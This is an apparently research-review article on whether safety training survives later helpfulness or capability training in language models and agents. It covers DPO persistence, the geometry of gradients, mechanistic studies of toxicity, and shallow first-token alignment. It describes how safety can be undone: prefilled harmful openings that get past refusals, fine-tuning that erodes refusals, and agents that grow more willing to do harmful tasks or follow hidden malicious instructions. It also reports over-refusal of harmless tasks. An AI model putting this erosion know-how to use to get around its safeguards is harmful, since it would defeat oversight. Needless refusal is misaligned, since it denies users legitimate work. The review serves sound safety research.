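A figure above 100% means the second stage improved safety, and a negative figure means the model ended up less helpful than with safety training alone. Plaut suspects the figures above 100% are noise.

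The March version reported higher safety persistence for the first three models, 90% at $\beta = 0.05$ (confidence interval 84–97%) and 94% at $\beta = 0.1$ (84–108%). Those figures are averages of two percentages, one for each evaluator. Averaging the scores before calculating the percentage gives 85% and 91% for the same models, and including NeMo lowers both to 84%.

At rank 64, safety persistence was 80% at $\beta = 0.05$ (74–86%) and 92% at $\beta = 0.1$ (83–102%), so the result doesn't depend on using small matrices. Helpfulness persistence was 17% at $\beta = 0.05$ (4–27%) and −16% at $\beta = 0.1$ (−244% to 17%). The −16% is almost meaningless because it depends heavily on Qwen's figure of −132%, which has an interval of −1,040% to −24%. The ratio becomes this unstable when the two single-objective models have similar helpfulness scores.

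These safety figures are within the chat results' range of 54% to 99%. The agent result isn't unusual among studies that used DPO in both stages, though Plaut contrasts it with earlier chat research.

### A weak second stage

Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective. The published scores support this. The table below averages them over the four source models and both evaluators at rank 16.

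| Training | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 | Safety, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source models) | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 | 1.69 | 2.18 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 | 1.83 | 2.05 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.97 |

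Helpfulness training alone did not change average helpfulness. Three of the models improved slightly at $\beta = 0.05$, but Llama fell from 2.26 to 1.95. The source models were already fairly helpful, so they may have had little left to learn from these pairs.

That can't explain what happened after safety training, which had lowered helpfulness to 1.48 at $\beta = 0.05$ and left plenty of room for improvement. The second stage recovered only 0.14 of the 0.73 points lost and lowered safety by 0.15 points. If the two scores kept changing in that ratio, a helpfulness stage strong enough to restore the original helpfulness would bring safety down to about 1.6, not far above where it started. This is a crude extrapolation, but it shows that we can infer little about stronger training from the 84% figure.

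In the results for individual models, too, larger helpfulness gains tended to come with larger safety losses. The correlation between the two is about 0.8 across the eight combinations of model and $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, helpfulness training after safety training raised Phi 4's helpfulness by 0.32 and lowered its safety by 0.27, both the largest changes of any model. Helpfulness rose by less than 0.1 for the other three models, which could easily be chance. At $\beta = 0.1$, NeMo had both the largest helpfulness gain and the largest safety loss.

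The two training orders gave similar scores. At $\beta = 0.05$, safety was 2.24 with safety first and 2.13 with helpfulness first, and helpfulness was 1.62 and 1.58, respectively. The additive theory predicts that order won't matter. If safety training had made the models harder to change later, one would expect a larger difference.

High safety persistence and low helpfulness persistence are mostly the same finding, because both reflect that safety training moved these models much further than helpfulness training did. Suppose both training orders end at the same point on a straight line between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models, a fraction $t$ of the way from the first to the second. Safety persistence is then $1 - t$ and helpfulness persistence is $t$, so they add up to 100%. Plaut's averages add up to 95% at $\beta = 0.05$ and 88% at $\beta = 0.1$.

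### What the helpfulness pairs rewarded

The rule for selecting pairs may explain part of this weakness. The maximum score is 3 and the two scores in a pair must differ by at least 2, so the rejected trajectory in a helpfulness pair can score at most 1. The safety-trained model's answer to the medication request scored 2, so a trajectory with that score could never be the rejected one. Helpfulness training could penalise an agent for failing at a task or giving up on it, but not for asking a sensible question that the evaluator considered fairly helpful.

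The results also depended on which evaluator labelled the pairs. The March version reports both evaluators' scores for every trained model, so readers can separate the effect of the training labels from that of the test evaluator. This table shows safety persistence calculated from the average scores of the original three source models, with the result for $\beta = 0.05$ before the one for $\beta = 0.1$.

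| Training labels from | Tested by Qwen 3 32B | Tested by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 109%, 109% | 98%, 87% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73%, 82% | 69%, 74% |

Models trained on GPT-5 mini's labels kept more of their safety gain than models trained on Qwen 3 32B's labels, whichever evaluator tested them. The models trained on Qwen's labels lost about a quarter of their gain. The overall average doesn't show this difference between the two sets of labels.

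A likely reason is that GPT-5 mini's helpfulness ratings favoured safer agents. The five models in the GPT-5 family were the safest in the dataset. On average, GPT-5 mini rated them 0.43 points more helpful than the open-weight models, while Qwen 3 32B rated them only 0.07 points higher. GPT-5 mini may have favoured trajectories from models like itself, or it may have been better at recognising good work. Either way, the preferred agent was probably also the safer one in more of GPT-5 mini's helpfulness pairs than in Qwen 3 32B's.

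Helpfulness training alone produced results that fit this explanation. In the four-model results at $\beta = 0.05$, it raised average safety by 0.25 points with GPT-5 mini's labels but by only 0.01 with Qwen 3 32B's. The PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness pairs had a similar effect in the chat experiments by Bhandari and colleagues. So how much safety survives can depend on which model judges helpfulness, even when the tasks and trajectories are identical.

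### The trade-off, and training on both objectives at once

The negative correlation between safety and helpfulness across training configurations was almost as strong at rank 64 ($R^2 = 0.75$) as at rank 16 (0.77). On the line fitted in the March version, a gain of one point in helpfulness went with a loss of 0.83 points in safety.

Part of this correlation comes from the large difference between models with and without safety training, since two well-separated groups of points will always lie near some line. But the trade-off also appears within the safety-trained group, as the eight averages in the earlier table that involve safety data have an $R^2$ of about 0.6.

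Some models in Plaut's dataset scored well on both safety and helpfulness. Qwen 3 32B gave GPT-5 an average of 2.62 for safety and 2.49 for helpfulness, and GPT-5 mini gave it 2.28 and 2.66. According to Plaut, an agent usually gets a perfect safety score and a high helpfulness score if it uses its tools to gather information and then offers the user clear options without acting directly.

Plaut hoped that training on both objectives at once would teach the smaller models to do this. In the combined runs, the preferred trajectory again had to score at least 2 points higher, this time on the *average* of safety and helpfulness. These models fell on roughly the same trade-off line as the others. Plaut suggests that each source model may have a fixed level of capability, and that DPO only redirects it towards one objective or the other.

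The combined datasets were a poor test of that idea because they contained only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with over 10,000 for each single objective. Plaut trained on them for three passes instead of one, but this made up for only part of the difference.

The selection rule also left out the most useful comparisons, those between an agent that was both safe and helpful and one that finished the job by guessing. An average can't exceed 3, so a rejected trajectory had to average 1 or less. An agent that completed a task recklessly, with 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, would average 1.5 and could never be rejected. The source model's medication trajectory averages 2, so it couldn't be rejected either, but it could be preferred if the alternative scored 0 on both measures. The combined pairs therefore mostly taught models to avoid trajectories that were both unsafe and unhelpful.

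Even so, one group of combined runs gained a fair amount of safety and lost little helpfulness. With Qwen 3 32B's labels and $\beta = 0.1$, average safety rose by 0.48 points and helpfulness fell by only 0.12, according to GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5 mini's labels and the same beta, Qwen 3 32B scored the models 0.75 points higher for safety but 0.90 lower for helpfulness. A better-designed combined dataset might therefore do much better than these averages suggest.

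### Plaut's explanations

Plaut argues that the persistence can't be explained just by DPO tying the second stage to the safety-trained model. DPO tied the first stage to the source model in the same way, with the same beta, yet safety training changed the models far more than the second stage did. Regularisation also applies equally in both orders, so it can't explain why safety persisted better than helpfulness.

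The reply shows that regularisation alone can't explain the results. But it doesn't show whether safety training made the models resistant to change or the helpfulness pairs just had a weaker effect. Helpfulness training also had little effect on the source models, which became no more helpful even though they hadn't been through Plaut's safety training. This favours the second explanation.

Plaut's other hypothesis is that there may be many equally good ways to be helpful. Safety training could move a model's weights close to a safe one, which helpfulness training would then settle on. This is plausible, since a good agent's checking and asking contribute so much to both safety and helpfulness. But if it were true, we would expect a model to become much more helpful in the second stage while staying safe, and none of the averages show that.

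To test for real resistance, a researcher would first need a helpfulness stage that clearly works on the source models, and could then apply it to the safety-trained ones. Tracking preference accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs would also help. If accuracy rose while the agents' behaviour stayed the same, the problem would resemble what Menezes and colleagues found with refusals, where DPO produced excellent training scores but no change in behaviour.

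Plaut also acknowledges that the experiment was narrow. It used one benchmark, with 144 tasks, and one training method, DPO with LoRA. Apart from beta and the LoRA rank, Plaut kept the training settings fixed, mostly at standard values. The tools were simulated, and Plaut warns against assuming that the findings transfer directly to the real world. The test tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so the safety gains might be smaller with unfamiliar kinds of tools.

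### Other evidence on agents

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites the March version as direct support for its hypothesis that safety in chat doesn't fully transfer to agents. The poor safety scores of Plaut's source models do support the hypothesis, but the persistence result isn't very relevant to it because Plaut trained and tested safety in the same agent setting.

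Whether a model's capability determines the trade-off is easier to check, because other teams have trained two of the same source models. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of DPO in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. Their agents attempted each task four times, and a judge model compared the attempts in pairs and picked the safer and more appropriate one. The agents could also write out a safety check before acting and use a dedicated tool to refuse.

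Qwen 2.5 7B improved on both safety and helpfulness, so it evidently didn't face a fixed trade-off between them. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and similar harmless ones, its harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and its score on the harmless tasks that it didn't refuse rose from 0.51 to 0.61. On a separate test of ordinary tool use, its accuracy rose from 21.0% to 28.5%. Six repeat runs gave harm scores between 0.03 and 0.15, so the exact size of the safety gain is uncertain.

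Phi 4 did become less safe as it became more helpful. It was very cautious before training, refusing 43% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks, and training cut that to 19%. Its refusal rate on harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%, and it became more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in prompts or tool results. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction of change depends on how the model behaved before training.

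The explicit safety check seems to have helped Qwen with both objectives. Qwen trained without the check refused 59% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, and scored 0.42 instead of 0.61 on harmless tasks. Plaut's agents had no such step, so the difference between the two studies' results may come from how the agents reasoned as well as from the training method.

Other training methods have also improved both safety and helpfulness. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trains an agent on repaired versions of its own failures. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in their data, attack success fell from 77–88% to 50–59%, depending on the type of task. Task success rose from 9–16% to 34–43%. The agent started out so poor at the tasks that it could improve a lot without giving up any safety. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports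 substantial gains in both security and ordinary task performance for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Under its reward, an agent can't succeed by doing nothing, because it would fail the ordinary task.

The trade-off may still be hard to escape. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 families of tasks and found none that consistently did authorised work well and reliably blocked hidden harm. But an add-on that corrects the agent's reasoning raised completion of authorised work in all ten setups tested, and blocking stayed the same or improved in eight of them.

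Two other projects built DPO pairs that target the trade-off more directly than Plaut's combined pairs. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) covers models that control robots. In each of its pairs, both attempts start from the same position and complete the task, but only one does so safely. Because both attempts are equally helpful, the model can't lower its loss by learning to do less. Such pairs are harder to collect, and the data yielded only 607 of them.

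*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses preference pairs that penalise both kinds of mistake. When a tool the agent needs is missing, the preferred response says so and the rejected one invents a tool call. When the tool is available, the preferred response uses it correctly, and the rejected one can be a needless refusal. An agent trained on these pairs has to learn when to act, because becoming more cautious in general wouldn't be enough. Training could also teach the agent to ask the user. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a method in which agents carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions.

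Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, reject this approach entirely. They argue that training can teach a model to avoid harmful text because the harm is in the text itself. But whether an action is harmful depends on what the user has authorised and where the agent is running, and they think this context can't be trained into a model's weights. They want developers to limit each agent's permissions and enforce those limits outside the model.

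Plaut's results are some evidence against the strongest version of this view, since safety training raised scores by about a point on tasks the models hadn't seen. But the trained agents still fell well short of a perfect safety score, and in a hospital or a bank even a few wrong actions could be unacceptable. External limits would also keep working after another round of training, which matters because *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* argues that ordinary adaptation, including preference tuning, can make an agent's earlier unsafe behaviour recoverable while its usefulness stays the same or improves.

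## What changes inside the model

Measurements inside models give little sign that helpfulness training directly reverses the changes made by safety training. DPO for safety seems to leave a model's harmful abilities in place and make the model avoid using them, largely by changing how its responses begin. Later training could therefore make the model less safe by changing how responses begin again, without undoing much else. However, only one study seems to have taken such measurements while a model was trained with DPO on one objective and then on another, and its measurements are too coarse to show what caused the changes in behaviour.

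### Gradients and adapter movement

One natural explanation for forgetting is that the two objectives pull the weights in opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues tested this during the second stage of all eight of their training runs. At intervals, they took the gradient for the current objective, $g_{\text{current}}$, and computed a second gradient, $g_{\text{earlier}}$, from the DPO loss for the earlier objective on a fixed batch of pairs. They then compared the two directions:

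$$\cos = \frac{g_{\text{current}} \cdot g_{\text{earlier}}}{\|g_{\text{current}}\|\,\|g_{\text{earlier}}\|}$$

A value of −1 would mean that a step towards the current objective leads directly away from the earlier one, and +1 would mean that the same step serves both. A value of 0 means that the gradients are at right angles.

They also compared the LoRA adapters saved after each stage. The relative movement is $\|S_2 - S_1\| / \|S_1\|$, where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are vectors of all the adapter's weights after the first and second stages.

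| Dataset | Order of objectives | Gradient cosine | Relative movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Safety, then helpfulness | −0.004 | 9.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then safety | −0.007 | 9.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 0.000 | 4.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | −0.002 | 5.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety, then helpfulness | −0.003 | 9.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then safety | +0.028 | 9.1% |
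| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | +0.004 | 16.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | −0.001 | 16.0% |

The second-stage movement was also within half a degree of perpendicular to $S_1$ in every run. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition probably isn't the main cause of forgetting and suggest indirect drift instead. They call the evidence suggestive rather than causal because they measured only the LoRA parameters and used a single fixed batch for the earlier objective.

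The cosine also calls for caution because it was near zero whether later training weakened or strengthened the first objective. It was −0.004 on HH-RLHF, where helpfulness training cut the safety margin by about a quarter, and +0.004 on UltraFeedback, where honesty training nearly doubled the instruction-following margin. Objectives that help each other this much should have gradients pointing in similar directions. Since the cosine did not show this, it could also fail to show a real conflict.

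Noise is a likely reason. The gradient from a small batch partly reflects the quirks of its examples, and each run had only five to eight measurements. A useful control would be the cosine between gradients from two batches of the *same* objective. If that were also close to zero, we could learn almost nothing from the values in the table.

The adapter measurements have a different problem, which is that the norm after the first stage is close to what it would be before any training. LoRA adds two small matrices to each adapted weight matrix, and normally one starts with random values and the other with zeros. With the team's settings, the random values alone would give the adapter a norm of about $\sqrt{224 \times 32/3} \approx 48.9$, where 224 is the number of adapted weight matrices and 32 is the LoRA rank. After the first stage, the norm was between 48.8 and 49.4 in all eight runs.

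So $S_1$ consists mostly of random numbers left over from initialization, and the percentages don't compare the second stage with what the model learned in the first. The right angles are also expected, because almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a random one in a space with 84 million dimensions. On UltraFeedback, the norm grew enough to estimate roughly how far the first stage moved the adapter. If that movement was at right angles to the random start, its length was about 7.4, compared with 8.0 for the second stage. The second stage may therefore have changed the adapter about as much as the first.

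### Why steps at right angles can still reduce safety

Suppose the two gradients really are at right angles. Let $L_S$ be the safety loss, $g_S$ its gradient and $H_S$ the matrix that describes its curvature. A helpfulness step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $g_H$ changes the safety loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_S \approx -\eta\, g_S \cdot g_H + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_H^{\top} H_S\, g_H$$

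The first term is zero when the two directions are at right angles, but the second can still be large if safety is very sensitive to movement in the direction of the update. The effects of a slight opposition can also add up over hundreds of steps.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can also change direction, at first avoiding the directions that matter for safety and then curving into them. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $s$, which both start at zero. The helpfulness loss is $-u - cus$, and the damage to safety is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$. At first, only changing $u$ reduces the helpfulness loss, so safety appears unaffected. Once $u$ has grown, increasing $s$ reduces the loss too. After a short time $t$, $u \approx t$ and $s \approx ct^2/2$, so the damage is about $\lambda c^2 t^4/8$. Doubling the training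 time multiplies the damage by 16, so safety can look stable for a while and then fall quickly.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for early training. It requires safety to depend sharply on a few directions in weight space, and the helpfulness loss to curve towards them. Their main proof also assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned, although they say weaker conditions are enough.

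Their experiments support only part of the theory. They fine-tuned models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on seven datasets and measured how much the weight changes overlapped with the safety-sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the datasets that made the models more harmful mostly produced more overlap. With LoRA, which both Bhandari and colleagues and Plaut used, there was no clear relationship. The overlap score uses only the total change in the weights, so it can't show whether curvature caused the overlap.

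Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested more directly whether forgetting requires opposing gradients. They took several versions of Llama 3.1 8B that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary instruction examples. When they chose examples whose gradients conflicted little with safety, the attack success rate still reached 53–71%, compared with 63–83% for random examples. Gradient conflict usually made the damage worse but wasn't necessary for it.

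This was supervised fine-tuning of all the weights, and it was harsh enough that one version's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63% to 47%. A gentler DPO stage might do much less damage, even if it acted through the same mechanism.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

The effect of later training also depends on what safety training changed. Lee, Bai and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Each neuron in the model's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to its internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxic text from that state, then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in the direction the classifier used to detect toxicity. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them while the model generated text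 reduced the text's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

The team then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They built 24,576 pairs, but training converged after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxicity score fell to 0.208, with little loss of language quality.

DPO hardly changed the weights, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between old and new, and the toxic vectors were still there. They were less active because many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state away from the region that triggers them. A small intervention on seven neurons brought the toxicity score back to 0.458, so DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

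Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that these toxic neurons explain only a small part of the effect. They used activation patching, which copies activity from one version of a model into another. In each original model, they set only the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium and 17% in Mistral 7B, but only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

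Most of the reduction in toxicity came from slight shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, 52–58% of them contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reproduced about 85% of the reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and reduced toxicity more than DPO did in the other two models. These effects are large partly because the groups contain only neurons whose changes reduced the measured toxicity.

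Both teams think the toxic ability survives DPO, but their findings have different implications for later training. If safety depended on a few neurons, later training would have to affect those neurons to do much harm. Yang and colleagues warn that because the changes are spread so thinly, a small disruption anywhere could bring the harm back. But later training might struggle to undo a widely spread change by accident, because it would have to shift many neurons in the right combination. Neither team tested this with a second training stage. They also studied pretrained models continuing toxic text, which isn't the same as chat models refusing harmful requests.

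### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so lowering the first token's probability is enough to make the whole response unlikely. If training cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 50% to 0.05%, every harmful answer with that opening becomes 1,000 times less likely. But if the model did produce that opening, it might still finish the answer as before.

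The DPO loss allows this shortcut because it depends on the total log-probability of each response, regardless of which tokens change. At $\beta = 0.1$, the thousandfold cut in probability adds about 0.69 to the reward margin.

To look for the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained versions. They gave both versions harmful answers to 330 requests and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each position. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

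They also started the pretrained models' responses with a few words of refusal. Llama's rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. Models apparently learn how to continue a refusal during pretraining, so safety training only has to make the model begin one. This is also a weakness, because the Llama chat model often continued a harmful answer once it was under way, in 42% of cases after five tokens and 57% after forty.

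Those were finished chat models, so the results don't isolate the effect of DPO. Zhao and colleagues tested models trained with DPO and also found most of the change in the first few tokens. The models' internal separation of harmful and safe content stayed close to the original. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Under its assumptions, the training gradient is very small at late positions, where the model has a long opening to continue, so each update barely changes those positions.

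Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found that DPO can affect later tokens than this suggests. They took three models with their built-in safeguards removed and measured how much less likely each token of 200 unsafe responses became after DPO on safety pairs. At positions 20 to 100, the average log-probability fell by 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. Even so, attacks that started the model on a harmful answer succeeded 34% to 60% of the time. Making one harmful wording unlikely doesn't ensure the model will write something safe instead.

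Kumar and colleagues also split the safety training into three DPO stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and updated the reference model after each. The average fall at those later positions grew to 9.0, and the success rate of the same attacks dropped to 15–29%. The order of the pairs may have contributed, but updating the reference also lets each stage move the model further from the original. A helpfulness stage that uses the safety-trained model as its reference can likewise move away from that model, so this choice of reference may protect safety less than one might hope.

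### What this predicts for later training

If safety depends mainly on how a response begins, later training should do most damage there, and protecting the first few tokens should preserve safety. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning chat models with a loss that limited how much training could change the first five tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the Llama model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the limit, it rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The Gemma model stayed at about 2% either way, so later training doesn't always disturb the opening. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) found that constraining a small set of safety-related tokens helped preserve safety, with a better trade-off when the constraint weakened later in the response.

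Both tests used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a compliant opening whenever an example begins with one. DPO treats openings differently. If the two responses in a pair share their first $k$ tokens, the probabilities of those tokens cancel:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \sum_{t>k} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t>k} \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

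When both answers in a pair start with the same words, the probability of those words cancels out of the DPO loss for both the trained model and the reference model. Training on the pair therefore doesn't directly make that opening more or less likely. Helpfulness pairs that compare two compliant answers with similar openings should thus do little direct damage to refusals, which could help explain why DPO on helpfulness data sometimes leaves safety almost unchanged. Pairs in which an answer is preferred to a refusal do directly train the model against refusing.

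The protection is probably incomplete, because the model uses the same weights at every position and the two responses in many preference pairs differ from the first word onward. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that DPO on only the early part of each response worked about as well as DPO on whole responses. Helpfulness training may therefore also act mostly near the start, although that early part can be much longer than the few words that begin a refusal. No study seems to track the first tokens through DPO for safety and then DPO for helpfulness. Such a study would test the prediction directly.

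Guo and colleagues examined what happens to refusals after supervised fine-tuning on ordinary examples. They decoded the model's internal state at every layer, just before the first token of its response, to see whether refusal words or compliance words were stronger. Refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but compliance words rose earlier and were stronger by the last layer, so the refusal signal no longer determined the response.

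They then copied the final-layer state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held. They take this as evidence that the last layer controls whether the model refuses. But the final-layer state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal no matter where in the network the damage occurred.

Starting one fine-tuned model's responses with an apology cut its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that the earlier safety learning survived, but Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in models that had never had safety training. Training on just ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, which is the best evidence that the damage was shallow.

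## Other kinds of later training, and published training pipelines

Many researchers expect later training to overwrite safety because they have seen this happen after supervised fine-tuning. The largest losses come from experiments that differ from sequential DPO in several ways at once, and some of the tests also measure things other than a loss of safety. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code seems to reduce safety less. In published training pipelines, average safety scores mostly change by only a few points between stages, although some of those averages combine large changes in opposite directions.

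### Where the expectation comes from

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary, harmless data can make it unsafe, even when the developer doesn't intend that. Qi, Zeng and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* The risk matters for anyone who downloads an open model and adapts it to their own work. Plaut expected the same to happen with agents but found that 84% of the safety gain survived.

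Other researchers have deliberately removed safeguards by training models on harmful examples, but that says little about the effects of ordinary training.

### Supervised fine-tuning in both orders

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, directly compared safety training before and after capability training. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one capability task, for 100 steps each, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They chose the pretrained version because a chat model's refusals could have made forgetting harder to measure.

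The capability tasks were school science questions (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2). There were also three safety tasks:

- ToxiGenQA asks whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic.
- BBQ asks questions that tempt a model to rely on stereotypes, such as whether the rich or the poor people in a neighbourhood use drugs. Often the right answer is that the text doesn't say.
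- SaFeRDialogues teaches a model to reply gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark.

The table shows how much accuracy the safety task lost when it came first. The last column shows how much the capability task lost in the opposite order, where a negative number means a gain.

| Safety task | Capability task | Safety accuracy before and after capability training | Safety loss (points) | Capability loss in the opposite order (points) |
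|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | ARC | 91.2% → 84.3% | 6.87 | 0.10 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA | 91.2% → 87.2% | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA 2 | 91.2% → 53.1% | 38.05 | 9.29 |
| BBQ | ARC | 98.0% → 54.6% | 43.45 | 1.02 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA | 98.0% → 51.2% | 46.85 | 16.87 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA 2 | 98.0% → 84.5% | 13.52 | 7.37 |
| SaFeRDialogues | ARC | 97.5% → 94.3% | 3.21 | 0.38 |
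| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA | 97.5% → 96.6% | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA 2 | 97.5% → 93.1% | 4.36 | −1.00 |

The safety task lost more than the capability task in all nine pairings. On average, the safety task lost 17.9 points and the capability task lost 3.8. In one of the severe cases, the model could barely tell toxic statements from harmless ones after training on CommonsenseQA 2, scoring close to the roughly 50% that guessing would give.

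However, scores on some capability tasks had much less room to fall. After training on CommonsenseQA 2, the model scored only 61.1% on it, and guessing gives 50%. Later training on BBQ lowered that score by 7.4 points, two thirds of its lead over guessing. In the opposite order, the BBQ score fell 13.5 points, only about a fifth of its lead over the 33% that guessing would give. By this measure, the capability task in that pair lost more. The pretrained model also probably knew a lot of science and common sense already, while it had to learn from scratch when to answer that a question can't be settled.

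A bigger problem is that two of the three safety tasks are multiple-choice. A model that has become worse at labelling toxic statements might still refuse to write one. In the *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* comparison, two models recognised harmful content about equally well but behaved very differently. BBQ is also partly a reasoning test, as Ung and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that similarity between the question formats affects how much the model forgets.

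SaFeRDialogues is the only one of the three safety tasks in which the model writes its own replies, which makes it the closest to the chat experiments with DPO. Scores on it also fell the least, by at most 4.4 points. But an automatic classifier scored the replies only for toxicity, so the test could easily miss a model that stayed polite but lost the behaviour the training was meant to teach.

The losses also differed across demographic groups, which a developer who checks only the average could miss. When training on CommonsenseQA 2 followed ToxiGenQA, accuracy for the worst-affected group fell by 10.1 points more than the average. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims after every one of the three capability tasks.

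### Sharp minima

To explain why safety tasks lost more, Ung and colleagues looked at the shape of the loss around the model's weights after the first task. Let $\theta_A$ be the weights after task A, $\theta_{AB}$ the weights after task B as well, and $\Delta\theta$ the difference between them. If training on task A reached a minimum of its loss $L_A$, the gradient there is zero, and the damage depends on the curvature:

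$$L_A(\theta_{AB}) - L_A(\theta_A) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_A$, and $\rho(H)$ is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, which gives the curvature in the steepest direction. Doubling the curvature doubles the maximum damage, and doubling the distance moved quadruples it. Near a sharp minimum, where the curvature is high, even a small move can raise $L_A$ a lot.

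The team estimated $\rho(H)$ from 50 training examples for each of the six tasks. ToxiGenQA and BBQ had much sharper minima than the capability tasks, while SaFeRDialogues did not. Across the tasks, curvature explained most of the variation in average forgetting ($R^2 = 0.85$). However, the reported significance level is consistent with a regression on only six points, and the two sharp tasks could be producing the correlation. The bound also gives only a maximum, and later training can move the weights a long way without doing any harm if it avoids the steep directions.

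The learning rate results gave mixed support for the bound. A higher learning rate in the second stage caused more forgetting, as the bound suggests, because the weights move further. A higher rate in the first stage should lead to a wider minimum and less forgetting, but while it reduced forgetting for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues, it increased it for ToxiGenQA.

DPO could also produce sharp minima, so this account alone is no reason to expect safety to last longer under DPO. It does suggest that a small second-stage update is safer, whichever loss the developer uses.

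### Agents trained on harmless tasks

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training on harmless examples makes agents more dangerous. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach chat models to navigate websites or complete tasks by writing code, and tested the agents on both harmless and harmful tasks before and after training.

| Model and type of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
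|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
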